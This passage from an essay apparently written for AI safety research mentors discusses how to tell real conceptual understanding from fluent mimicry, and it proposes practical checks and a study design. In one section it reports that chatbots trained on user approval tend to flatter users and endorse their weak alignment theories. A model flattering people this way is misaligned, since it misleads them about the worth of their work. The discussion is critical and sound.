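The 2025 criticism by Rajcic and Søgaard goes beyond borderline cases about cheese. The measure treats the mouse as the only decision-maker in its world. Suppose a second mouse is competing for the cheese. If the second mouse walks away, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which. Game theory can model this, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. So someone who reports a trading program's goal-directedness to three decimal places may have assumed that the other traders never react to it. The number is correct given that assumption, but its precision draws attention away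 from the assumption.

Critics can also sound clearer than their evidence allows. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded. But each task was only to separate two clouds of points. Calling this a goal is a stretch, and the word seems to change meaning between the argument about mice and the experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that they may have used the wrong kind of classifier, though they think the reason for the failure is deeper.

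Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) still lists precise definitions of goals and beliefs among the things mathematicians should look for. One obstacle is that behaviour alone can't determine both a goal and a belief. A mouse that runs from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may love cheese and have its sense of smell reversed. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice 0.69. Adding a minus sign for avoidance, as they suggest, would give both −0.69, even though one of them wants cheese. Arghal and colleagues try to supply the missing evidence about beliefs by recovering maps from a language model's internal activity and comparing its moves with what it seems to believe about the grid.

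### Why listeners are misled

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated a matter enough, because nobody can investigate everything to the end. This is usually reasonable, since understanding something does make it easier to sort cases, see connections, generate explanations and tell other people about it. But a system of ideas can provide the same ease without being true, and someone designing one to persuade has an advantage because it doesn't have to fit the facts. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use.

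This is a problem for the four markers, because they record something close to sorting cases and generating explanations. A mentee with a seductive but mistaken theory of agency may show the markers more readily than one whose view is accurate but untidy.

New vocabulary can hide confusion even when the mathematics is correct. Levine describes two models of an agent. In the first, the agent maximises a utility function. In the second, it has a "goal distribution", a set of probabilities for what it would like to observe, and acts to avoid surprise. For example, a creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Levine shows that the two models are partly translations of each other, since the logarithm of the goal distribution serves as a utility function. The second model also adds a direct value on gaining information. A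 mentee who learns the second model may feel that "wanting is really a kind of predicting" explains wanting. But if they have used only the part that translates, they have just restated the utility-function account of why the creature puts on a coat.

In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research seem better. In an online experiment, 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the quality of research from the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to rate whichever abstract had the equation more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine didn't show this effect.

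The exception is only partly reassuring for mentors with technical training. Eriksson's equation was irrelevant, so a reader who followed it could dismiss it at once. Shimi's formula was about the right subject, and finding its fault took a calculation. Technical readers may also give more credit to a formula they can follow than to an argument in prose, but this experiment couldn't detect that effect.

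Delivery matters as well as content. Rowland-Morin and colleagues (1991) found that examiners in surgery students' oral examinations gave higher marks for direct eye contact and a moderate pace than for looking away and answering slowly. An oral examination is fairly similar to a mentoring meeting, although surgical questions usually have accepted answers. Delivery could plausibly count for more on a question about agency, because the mentor may not know the answer either and so has less to check the mentee's answer against.

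*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Carpenter et al., 2013) examined students' judgements of their own learning. Students watched one of two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one, she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they didn't remember significantly more. In a second experiment, students could also study a written script after the video, and again the instructor's fluency made no significant difference to what they learned.

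The roles are reversed in mentoring, where the expert listens and the learner explains. Still, mentors often judge a meeting by whether they felt they understood the mentee's idea, and fluency increased this kind of feeling in the students. A mentor can check by trying to restate the idea the next day without notes. If they can restate little of it, the feeling probably came from the delivery, though they may also just have forgotten the idea.

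### Mimicry

Education researchers use the term *threshold concept* for an idea that changes how a student sees a whole subject once they grasp it. Jan Meyer and Ray Land, who introduced the term, observed that students can spend a long time only partly grasping such an idea. During that time, they may mimic people who understand it, using the right words and making the right moves without the understanding that normally produces them.

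Margaret Kiley and Gina Wisker (2009) applied the idea to doctoral research in *Threshold Concepts in Research Education and Evidence of Threshold Crossing*. They asked experienced supervisors how they recognise a conceptual breakthrough in their students. The threshold concepts they found included what it means to make an argument, use a theory and create knowledge. These are more general than "goal" or "agent", but the supervisors, much like a mentor, had to infer a change in someone's thinking from how the person talked, wrote and worked.

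The study shows what supervisors take as evidence, but it doesn't measure how often they are right. A supervisor who mistook mimicry for a breakthrough would still report one. Supervisors may also remember the change as more sudden than it was, particularly when the student later finished a good thesis.

In agency research, a mentee who has read Rajcic and Søgaard might mimic their argument by saying, whenever someone mentions a goal, that goals are only in the eye of the beholder. Later in the same meeting, the mentee says that the grid-walking model was "really trying" to get the key and that the experimenters failed to notice. Repeating the slogan hasn't changed how the mentee thinks about the model. A mentee who had absorbed the argument might still believe that the model wanted the key, but would feel some need to reconcile the two remarks.

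A mentee who uses the right vocabulary without understanding it may not be pretending. People often learn a way of speaking before they understand it, as children recite numbers before they can count objects, and using the words may help them understand. Mentees may not even know they are confused, because someone who has never understood the ideas may imagine that understanding feels like using the vocabulary fluently. A mentor who treats every borrowed phrase as a fraud will teach mentees to keep quiet. The mentor only needs to avoid counting the phrase as evidence of understanding yet.

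Whole groups can mimic understanding too. If a mentor and their former and current students all use "optimisation pressure" in the same way, none of them has a reason to ask what it means, and an outsider who asks may sound like the most confused person in the room.

### Insight without clear expression

The opposite mistake is to overlook someone who has the insight but can't express it. Besides Faraday, Soares gives the example of Archimedes in the MIRI post. Archimedes could do useful work in both integral and differential calculus some two thousand years before people could formalise and teach it. If a mentor had asked him to define a limit, he couldn't have answered, because nobody had the concept yet.

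Soares also describes a case in which the listeners were right to be unimpressed. In 1998, some people had a strong sense that AI might be dangerous but talked nonsense when they tried to explain why. Soares thinks the basic worry was sound, but that scientists who heard these people could tell, correctly, that their concepts didn't hold together. So a mentor who finds that a mentee is confused should still check whether the mentee has noticed something important.

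Such examples are easy to overuse. We remember Faraday and Archimedes because their intuitions were right. There were probably many more people whose inarticulate hunches led nowhere, but few records of them survive. Both men also had evidence besides their explanations, since Faraday kept discovering new electromagnetic phenomena and Archimedes got correct answers. A mentee who can't explain an idea has similar evidence if they repeatedly pick the right case to examine or predict where someone else's definition will fail, but not if they only report a strong feeling of being close to an answer.

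Wentworth thinks this mistake is common with theorists. According to *MATS Models*, experience in machine learning shows up on a CV, and a good writing sample is decent evidence of writing skill, but skill at theory is the hardest to recognise, especially when would-be theorists explain things badly, as Wentworth says they usually do. If so, selecting mentees by how clearly they talk would exclude many of the people a programme in agent foundations most wants. Wentworth gives no figures, and theorists whom every programme had overlooked would be hard to count.

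Wentworth responded by putting people in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and someone who draws out and writes up the others' ideas. Wentworth also devised an exercise for turning a vague idea into a mathematical conjecture with a partner's help. It starts with a story, such as someone planning a party for ten people who could all be doing countless other things that night. The next step is to make a concrete claim, in this case that the ten invitations must give the same time and place or the party won't happen. The claim is then generalized to say that a system's actions have to "point in the same direction" to steer part of the world into a narrow range of outcomes. The pair waits until then to ask what kind of mathematical object each part is and what the claim says formally.

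A mentee who began by saying "agency is, sort of, when things line up" would sound hopelessly confused, but could reach the general claim in half an hour with a patient partner who asked for examples without suggesting any. A mentor in a hurry may supply a neater version of the idea, which the mentee accepts out of politeness or relief. The mentor will then record an improvement in clarity even though the mentee has lost the original thought.

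Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, deliberately delays formal statements. Shimi reports that he abstracts and generalises much as mathematicians do in category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, but keeps the ideas and problems vague until they settle into their final form. Someone who saw the work halfway through might struggle to tell whether he was stuck.

Garrabrant can reasonably wait to formalise an idea because he is clearly able to write the mathematics later. When a mentee who has never formalised anything says they are keeping an idea vague on purpose, the mentor can't yet tell whether this is patience or avoidance. The mentor could leave the central idea vague and ask the mentee to formalise a smaller, related problem, such as the mouse with one turn to make. If they can, their vagueness about the larger idea is more likely to be deliberate. Otherwise,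 they may still have an insight but will need help expressing it.

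## Checks that are harder to pass without understanding

A mentee can ask a chatbot whether the grid-walking model wants the key and, within seconds, get a question with clear possible answers, a near miss, two serious objections and a list of subquestions. Some of this will be good, and the mentee may learn from it, as from a textbook. But a well-stated question used to be decent evidence that its author had spent time thinking, and that no longer holds for work prepared unobserved. If AI help lets 95% of mentees who understand and 95% of those who don't hand in a good counterexample, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the counterexample is no evidence of understanding.

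### What happened to cover letters

Economists have measured a similar change in hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for small projects. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely it engaged with the job. Before chatbots became common, a score one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. From spring 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut.

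Employers had good reason to care less about proposals. Among the workers they hired, a better proposal used to predict that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but later it didn't. The time a worker had spent on the application still predicted this almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see how long each worker had spent. Galdin and Silbert also estimate from a simulation that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often if proposals carried no information.

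Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it launched its own AI writing tool. The correlation between how well a cover letter fitted the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores. A mentor who stops trusting explanations might similarly rely on a mentee's university or earlier papers, which would disadvantage newcomers and wouldn't show whether the mentee had become less confused.

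In research writing, the sign may even have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 and estimated from the wording of abstracts which authors had used AI. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI help, but less likely if they were written with it. This doesn't show that AI caused the reversal, and complex writing isn't the same as clear thinking. Still, a mentor who keeps trusting an old sign may do worse than one who ignores it.

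### Theories that survived every objection

People who develop theories with a chatbot can also mislead themselves. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a LessWrong post, lists new AI alignment frameworks among the things users and chatbots commonly come up with together. It explains that developers train chatbots partly on which replies people like, and that the models are very good at working out what a particular user would like. A reader can't tell from the writing whether a paper produced this way has any value.

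Two accounts show how this affects the third marker, anticipating objections. *Amplified Alignment* describes listing problems with a proposed framework until "even opus ran out of ideas", Opus being one of Anthropic's models. It says the ideas were human and that Opus supplied the terminology and academic structure. *Could I have cracked the alignment code 34 years ago* describes putting each claim to three chatbots, over hundreds of iterations, and asking where it broke. Both writers looked for objections, as a mentor would have told them to, but surviving this process doesn't show whether their theories are right, because a chatbot can run out of objections to a bad theory too. Asking for harsher criticism may not help either, because, as *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* points out, a critic who attacks everything is no more useful than one who praises everything.

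eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, recommends showing the work to a different model from a fresh account, without saying whose it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give the verdict. If the verdict is bad, the author shouldn't take it back to the first model, which will probably explain it away. Newer models may be better judges than those of 2025, but deciding the weight in advance is a good idea with human critics too.

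A moderator commenting on *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* argues that people who post AI-written text implicitly vouch for each statement as interesting and worth adding to the conversation. A mentor can make this explicit by asking the mentee which of the objections on their list they would personally defend, and what is wrong with the others. The question works even if a chatbot wrote the whole list, so the mentor doesn't need to ban AI or detect its use.

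### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged whether something was an example of it a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. It also failed about 40% of the time when it had to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

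AI has improved a lot since then, so these error rates are a poor guide to current models. The explanation is more useful to a mentor. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example exposes the mistake. Models can be wrong in ways that no person would be, so a test designed for people may not work on them.

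A mentee who works with a model may present a correct definition that came from the model and still be as confused as before. As models improve, prepared work will contain fewer mistakes, and a mentor will learn less about the mentee from it.

Long before chatbots, physics teachers already had students who could solve textbook problems without understanding the physics. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of about 30 questions that need no calculation. Its wrong answers are beliefs that students really hold. In one question, a heavy truck hits a small car, and students have to say which exerts the greater force on the other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, which most students can recite, but many choose the truck.

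Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, compared the two kinds of question by setting two exam problems about electric circuits. Students had to calculate currents and voltages for one problem and, for the other, say what would happen to some light bulbs when a switch closed. About four in ten students did substantially worse on the light bulb problem, which a physicist would find much easier.

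Richard Hake's 1998 survey covered 62 physics courses with about 6,500 students, most of whom took the inventory before and after the course. Hake measured the gain as

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before),

with scores in per cent. In conventional courses the average gain was 0.23, so a class that started at 40% would finish at about 54%. In courses where students regularly discussed problems and got immediate feedback, it was 0.48, which would take the same class to about 69%. Teachers chose whether to send in their results, so the second figure may be flattering. Other researchers have questioned whether the inventory measures a single concept of force, because students' answers to related questions are only loosely connected.

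A mentor could build a small inventory of questions about agency, using wrong answers that mentees have actually given. For example, the mentor could ask which of these is true of a mouse that always turns left: (a) no utility function fits its behaviour, (b) some utility function fits, so the mouse has a goal, or (c) some utility function fits, but this alone shows nothing about goals. Shah's construction shows that (c) is correct. Few such questions exist, because researchers agree on much less about agency than physicists do about mechanics, so a mentor also needs checks that don't depend on an agreed answer.

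### Five checks for a mentor

The most obvious check is to have the mentee discuss an unfamiliar case on the spot, without AI. Stock examples and borrowed paragraphs are much less useful in this kind of transfer test. Each case takes some work to prepare and may be good for only one use if mentees talk to one another. The test can also be unfair, since someone who understands the mouse well may not notice that the same idea applies to something that looks very different. The mentor can then give a hint and record that the mentee needed it.

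A quicker check, which takes only a few minutes, is to change one condition in a familiar case. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, and someone moves its sensor into a small cupboard. The thermostat will now keep the cupboard at about 20°C and let the room's temperature drift. A mentee who had said that the thermostat "aims at a comfortable room" has to decide whether its aim has changed or was always to keep the sensor at 20°C. Memorising a verdict on thermostats won't help much. But a mentee can guess that any change the mentor mentions must matter, so the mentor should include some that don't, such as painting the thermostat green.

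Asking the same question again after several weeks, without warning, shows whether the mentee was only repeating the mentor's remarks or something they had read the night before. The mentee should still be able to give the same reasons, though not necessarily in the same words, and a word-for-word repeat suggests that they memorized the answer. They may also have changed their answer for a good reason, which they should be able to explain. The mentor has to keep a record of the first answer and can't use this check when a decision is due within days. A good second answer also doesn't show that the mentee understood the question the first time, because they may have learned more since.

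Having the mentee write down a prediction before any discussion prevents them from adjusting their opinion to fit the mentor's. eggsyntax presents this as a check for experimenters, telling authors to register in advance what their hypothesis predicts and then run the experiment. A commenter objects that plenty of science has no hypothesis or experiment, as when someone explains existing results. eggsyntax mostly agrees but fears that authors who have fooled themselves would use this objection as an excuse.

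The objection matters for conceptual work, because a proposal about what "goal" should mean doesn't predict any observation by itself. It does have consequences that people can work out, though. A mentor could describe ten pairs of mice and ask which mouse in each pair will score higher on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, then do the calculations with the mentee. Someone who guesses will get at least eight right only about 5% of the time, since

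(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055.

*MATS Models* describes another source of predictions. Participants take a claim and ask what evidence they would already expect to see if it were true. People can easily make a claim fit facts they already know, so the mentor should look for a consequence the mentee hasn't checked. The main difficulty is that somebody has to work out the right answers, which is impossible when the claim is vague.

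Comparing early and late work without dates helps keep the mentor's hopes from biasing the judgment. But if the mentee wrote the later piece with a chatbot's help, readers will be comparing the mentee with the chatbot. Transcripts of two ten-minute explanations given without notes are safer. Newly learned jargon can still reveal which is later, so the mentee could agree to avoid jargon both times. In a stricter version, the mentor gives each explanation to different readers and asks them to apply it to new cases. If readers of the later explanation get more cases right, that explanation is better for reasons that have little to do with style. This test takes several people's time and requires cases with clear answers.

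### Using the concept for something

The most demanding check is whether a mentee can use the concept. Shimi expects a definition to capture the intuitive idea it is meant to clarify and to serve the application its author has in mind. Shimi thinks the difficult part is arguing that a definition captures the idea, since anyone with some practice can produce a formal one. As an example of usefulness, Shimi was still using a chef's explanation of what different cooking techniques do to food years after hearing it in a class.

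Matching people's intuitions and being useful are both standards that a definition can too easily meet alone. A definition can match everyone's intuitions about mice and thermostats without being useful for anything. A useful definition may address a different question, as when someone replaces "Does it have goals?" with a question about shortest routes. A mentee should be able to say how well a definition meets each standard, and what they gave up on one to do better on the other.

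One successful use can also mislead, so Wentworth advises trying at least three. Wentworth compares this to fixing a point on a map, where a single bearing leaves a line of possible positions. A mentee might, for example, take MacDermott and colleagues' measure as a definition of goal-directedness and use it to score warehouse robots.

| Use | How far the definition helps |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a robot's route after someone moves a shelf | A good deal, if the robot has already coped with several layouts |
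| Making the robot deliver to a different place | Hardly at all, because the definition doesn't identify which part to change |
| Deciding which of two robots is more likely to resist an order to stop | Not by itself, because one robot may score higher only because someone has watched it make more moves |

A mentee who had used the definition only to forecast what a system will do might think it was finished. After trying to use it to change a goal and to judge how stubbornly a system will pursue one, they would know that it is mainly a forecasting tool and that the other two tasks require something more.

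Real applications can take months, and they depend on other skills. The mentee might fail because of bad code, or succeed because a collaborator quietly fixed the concept. So the mentor should ask what the concept contributed, preferably by asking the mentee to name a decision that would have been different without it.

### Asking without steering

A mentor can spoil most of these checks by giving away the answer. The partner in Wentworth's workshops, whom *MATS Models* calls a facilitator, asks for examples without contributing ideas. At minimum, a facilitator can replace the rubber duck that some programmers explain their problems to. A good facilitator also summarises what they have understood so far, but doesn't argue about whether the idea is right.

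Wentworth designed this role for developing ideas, so a mentor who uses it to assess a mentee needs to be stricter. Summarising is particularly risky, because a good summary may be clearer than what the mentee said, and the mentee only has to agree with it. The mentor can ask the mentee to summarise instead, or put a small mistake in the summary and see whether the mentee corrects it. Questions can also give away the answer. A mentor who asks "Isn't it really controlling the sensor?" has already made the point about the thermostat, but one who asks "What happens to the room now?" leaves the mentee to work it out.

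Holding back consistently is hard, especially for a mentor who enjoys explaining things. A recording helps, because the mentor can check afterwards who first mentioned each idea. The mentee learns less while the mentor holds back, so it makes sense to spend the first twenty minutes assessing and the rest teaching.

### Two answers about a chain letter

Suppose a mentor asks two mentees, separately and without notes, whether a chain letter has the goal of getting copied. The letter tells its readers to send ten copies to friends and threatens them with bad luck if they don't. People copy it by hand and often change a few words.

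Tom answers at once that it depends on what "goal" means. He separates at least three questions: whether the letter behaves as if it wanted copies, whether it represents that outcome, and whether it corrects for disturbances. He says that "yes" to the first would mean that assuming the letter wants copies helps predict what happens. He adds that a sceptic would object that it is only ink on paper, and that a virus would be a borderline case. He has shown all four markers in under a minute, and nothing he said is wrong.

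Rosa takes longer. She says the letter does describe an outcome, but so does a shopping list. Then she wonders what would happen if postage doubled. A letter in a drawer wouldn't respond. Over several rounds of copying, though, versions that called for three copies might spread better than versions that called for ten. She concludes that the family of letters may adjust to the price of stamps even though no single letter does.

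The mentor now supposes that everyone uses a photocopier, so all the letters are identical, and that postage then doubles. Both mentees write down what they expect before discussing it. Rosa writes that the chain will shrink or die out, because people no longer have different versions to choose between. Tom writes that the letter will get better at reaching its goal, since the copies are now accurate, and will start asking for fewer copies. He has treated the letter as something that notices the price of stamps, which his first answer didn't reveal.

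The mentor would probably have missed the difference by asking a leading question. If the mentor had asked, "Isn't it the family of letters that adapts, rather than the letter?", Tom would have agreed and explained the point fluently, and the mentor would have noted that both mentees drew the distinction.

Rosa is still confused about whether "the family of letters wants to be copied" means anything more than "the letters still around are the ones people copied". That is a good question, and the mentor can write it down and return to it in a month. One session is weak evidence about either mentee, because Rosa may have read about how ideas spread and evolve, and Tom may have misread the question about the photocopier. The mentor could find out by asking each of them about something else that people copy with small changes, such as a joke.

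### How to test the markers themselves

To find out whether the four markers are any good, researchers would need a measure of insight that doesn't depend on them. The checks above could provide one, in a study along these lines:

1. Recruit 120 people who are new to the subject, from mentoring programmes and university courses.
2. Randomly assign half of them to practise the markers on unrelated topics for two weeks, while the other half study agency.
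3. Interview everyone about the same question. Within each half, let a random half prepare with AI the day before, and give the others the question on arrival.
4. Have two raters independently record the four markers from transcripts, without knowing who is speaking or which group they were in.
5. Four weeks later, test everyone without AI on unfamiliar cases, changed conditions and predictions. People who haven't seen the interviews grade the answers against a pass mark set in advance.

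The researchers would then compare how often each marker appeared in people who passed the final test and people who failed it. If practice made the markers more common without raising the pass rate, that would be evidence that people can learn to produce the markers without understanding more. The interviews with AI preparation would show how informative each marker remains when anyone can get help with it. Fluent people might do well on both the interview and the final test, so the researchers should also measure verbal ability at the start and check whether the markers improve predictions based on verbal ability alone.

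With more participants, the study can estimate a marker's likelihood ratio more precisely. Suppose 40 of the 120 participants pass, and a marker appears in 32 of them and in 32 of the 80 who fail. The likelihood ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.7. With 30 people and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 3.7, so the marker could be nearly worthless or very informative. Even with 120 people, each half of the sample gives an interval from about 1.3 to 3.1, and the study could miss a moderate effect of practice.

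The design includes university students because agent foundations is a small field and probably couldn't supply 120 newcomers in a year. The students' results might not carry over to people who have already read the standard posts. Also, someone who reasons well about thermostats and chain letters might not do good research. The researchers could follow the participants who stay in the field and see whether other people adopt the distinctions they draw, but this would take years and probably involve only a handful of people.
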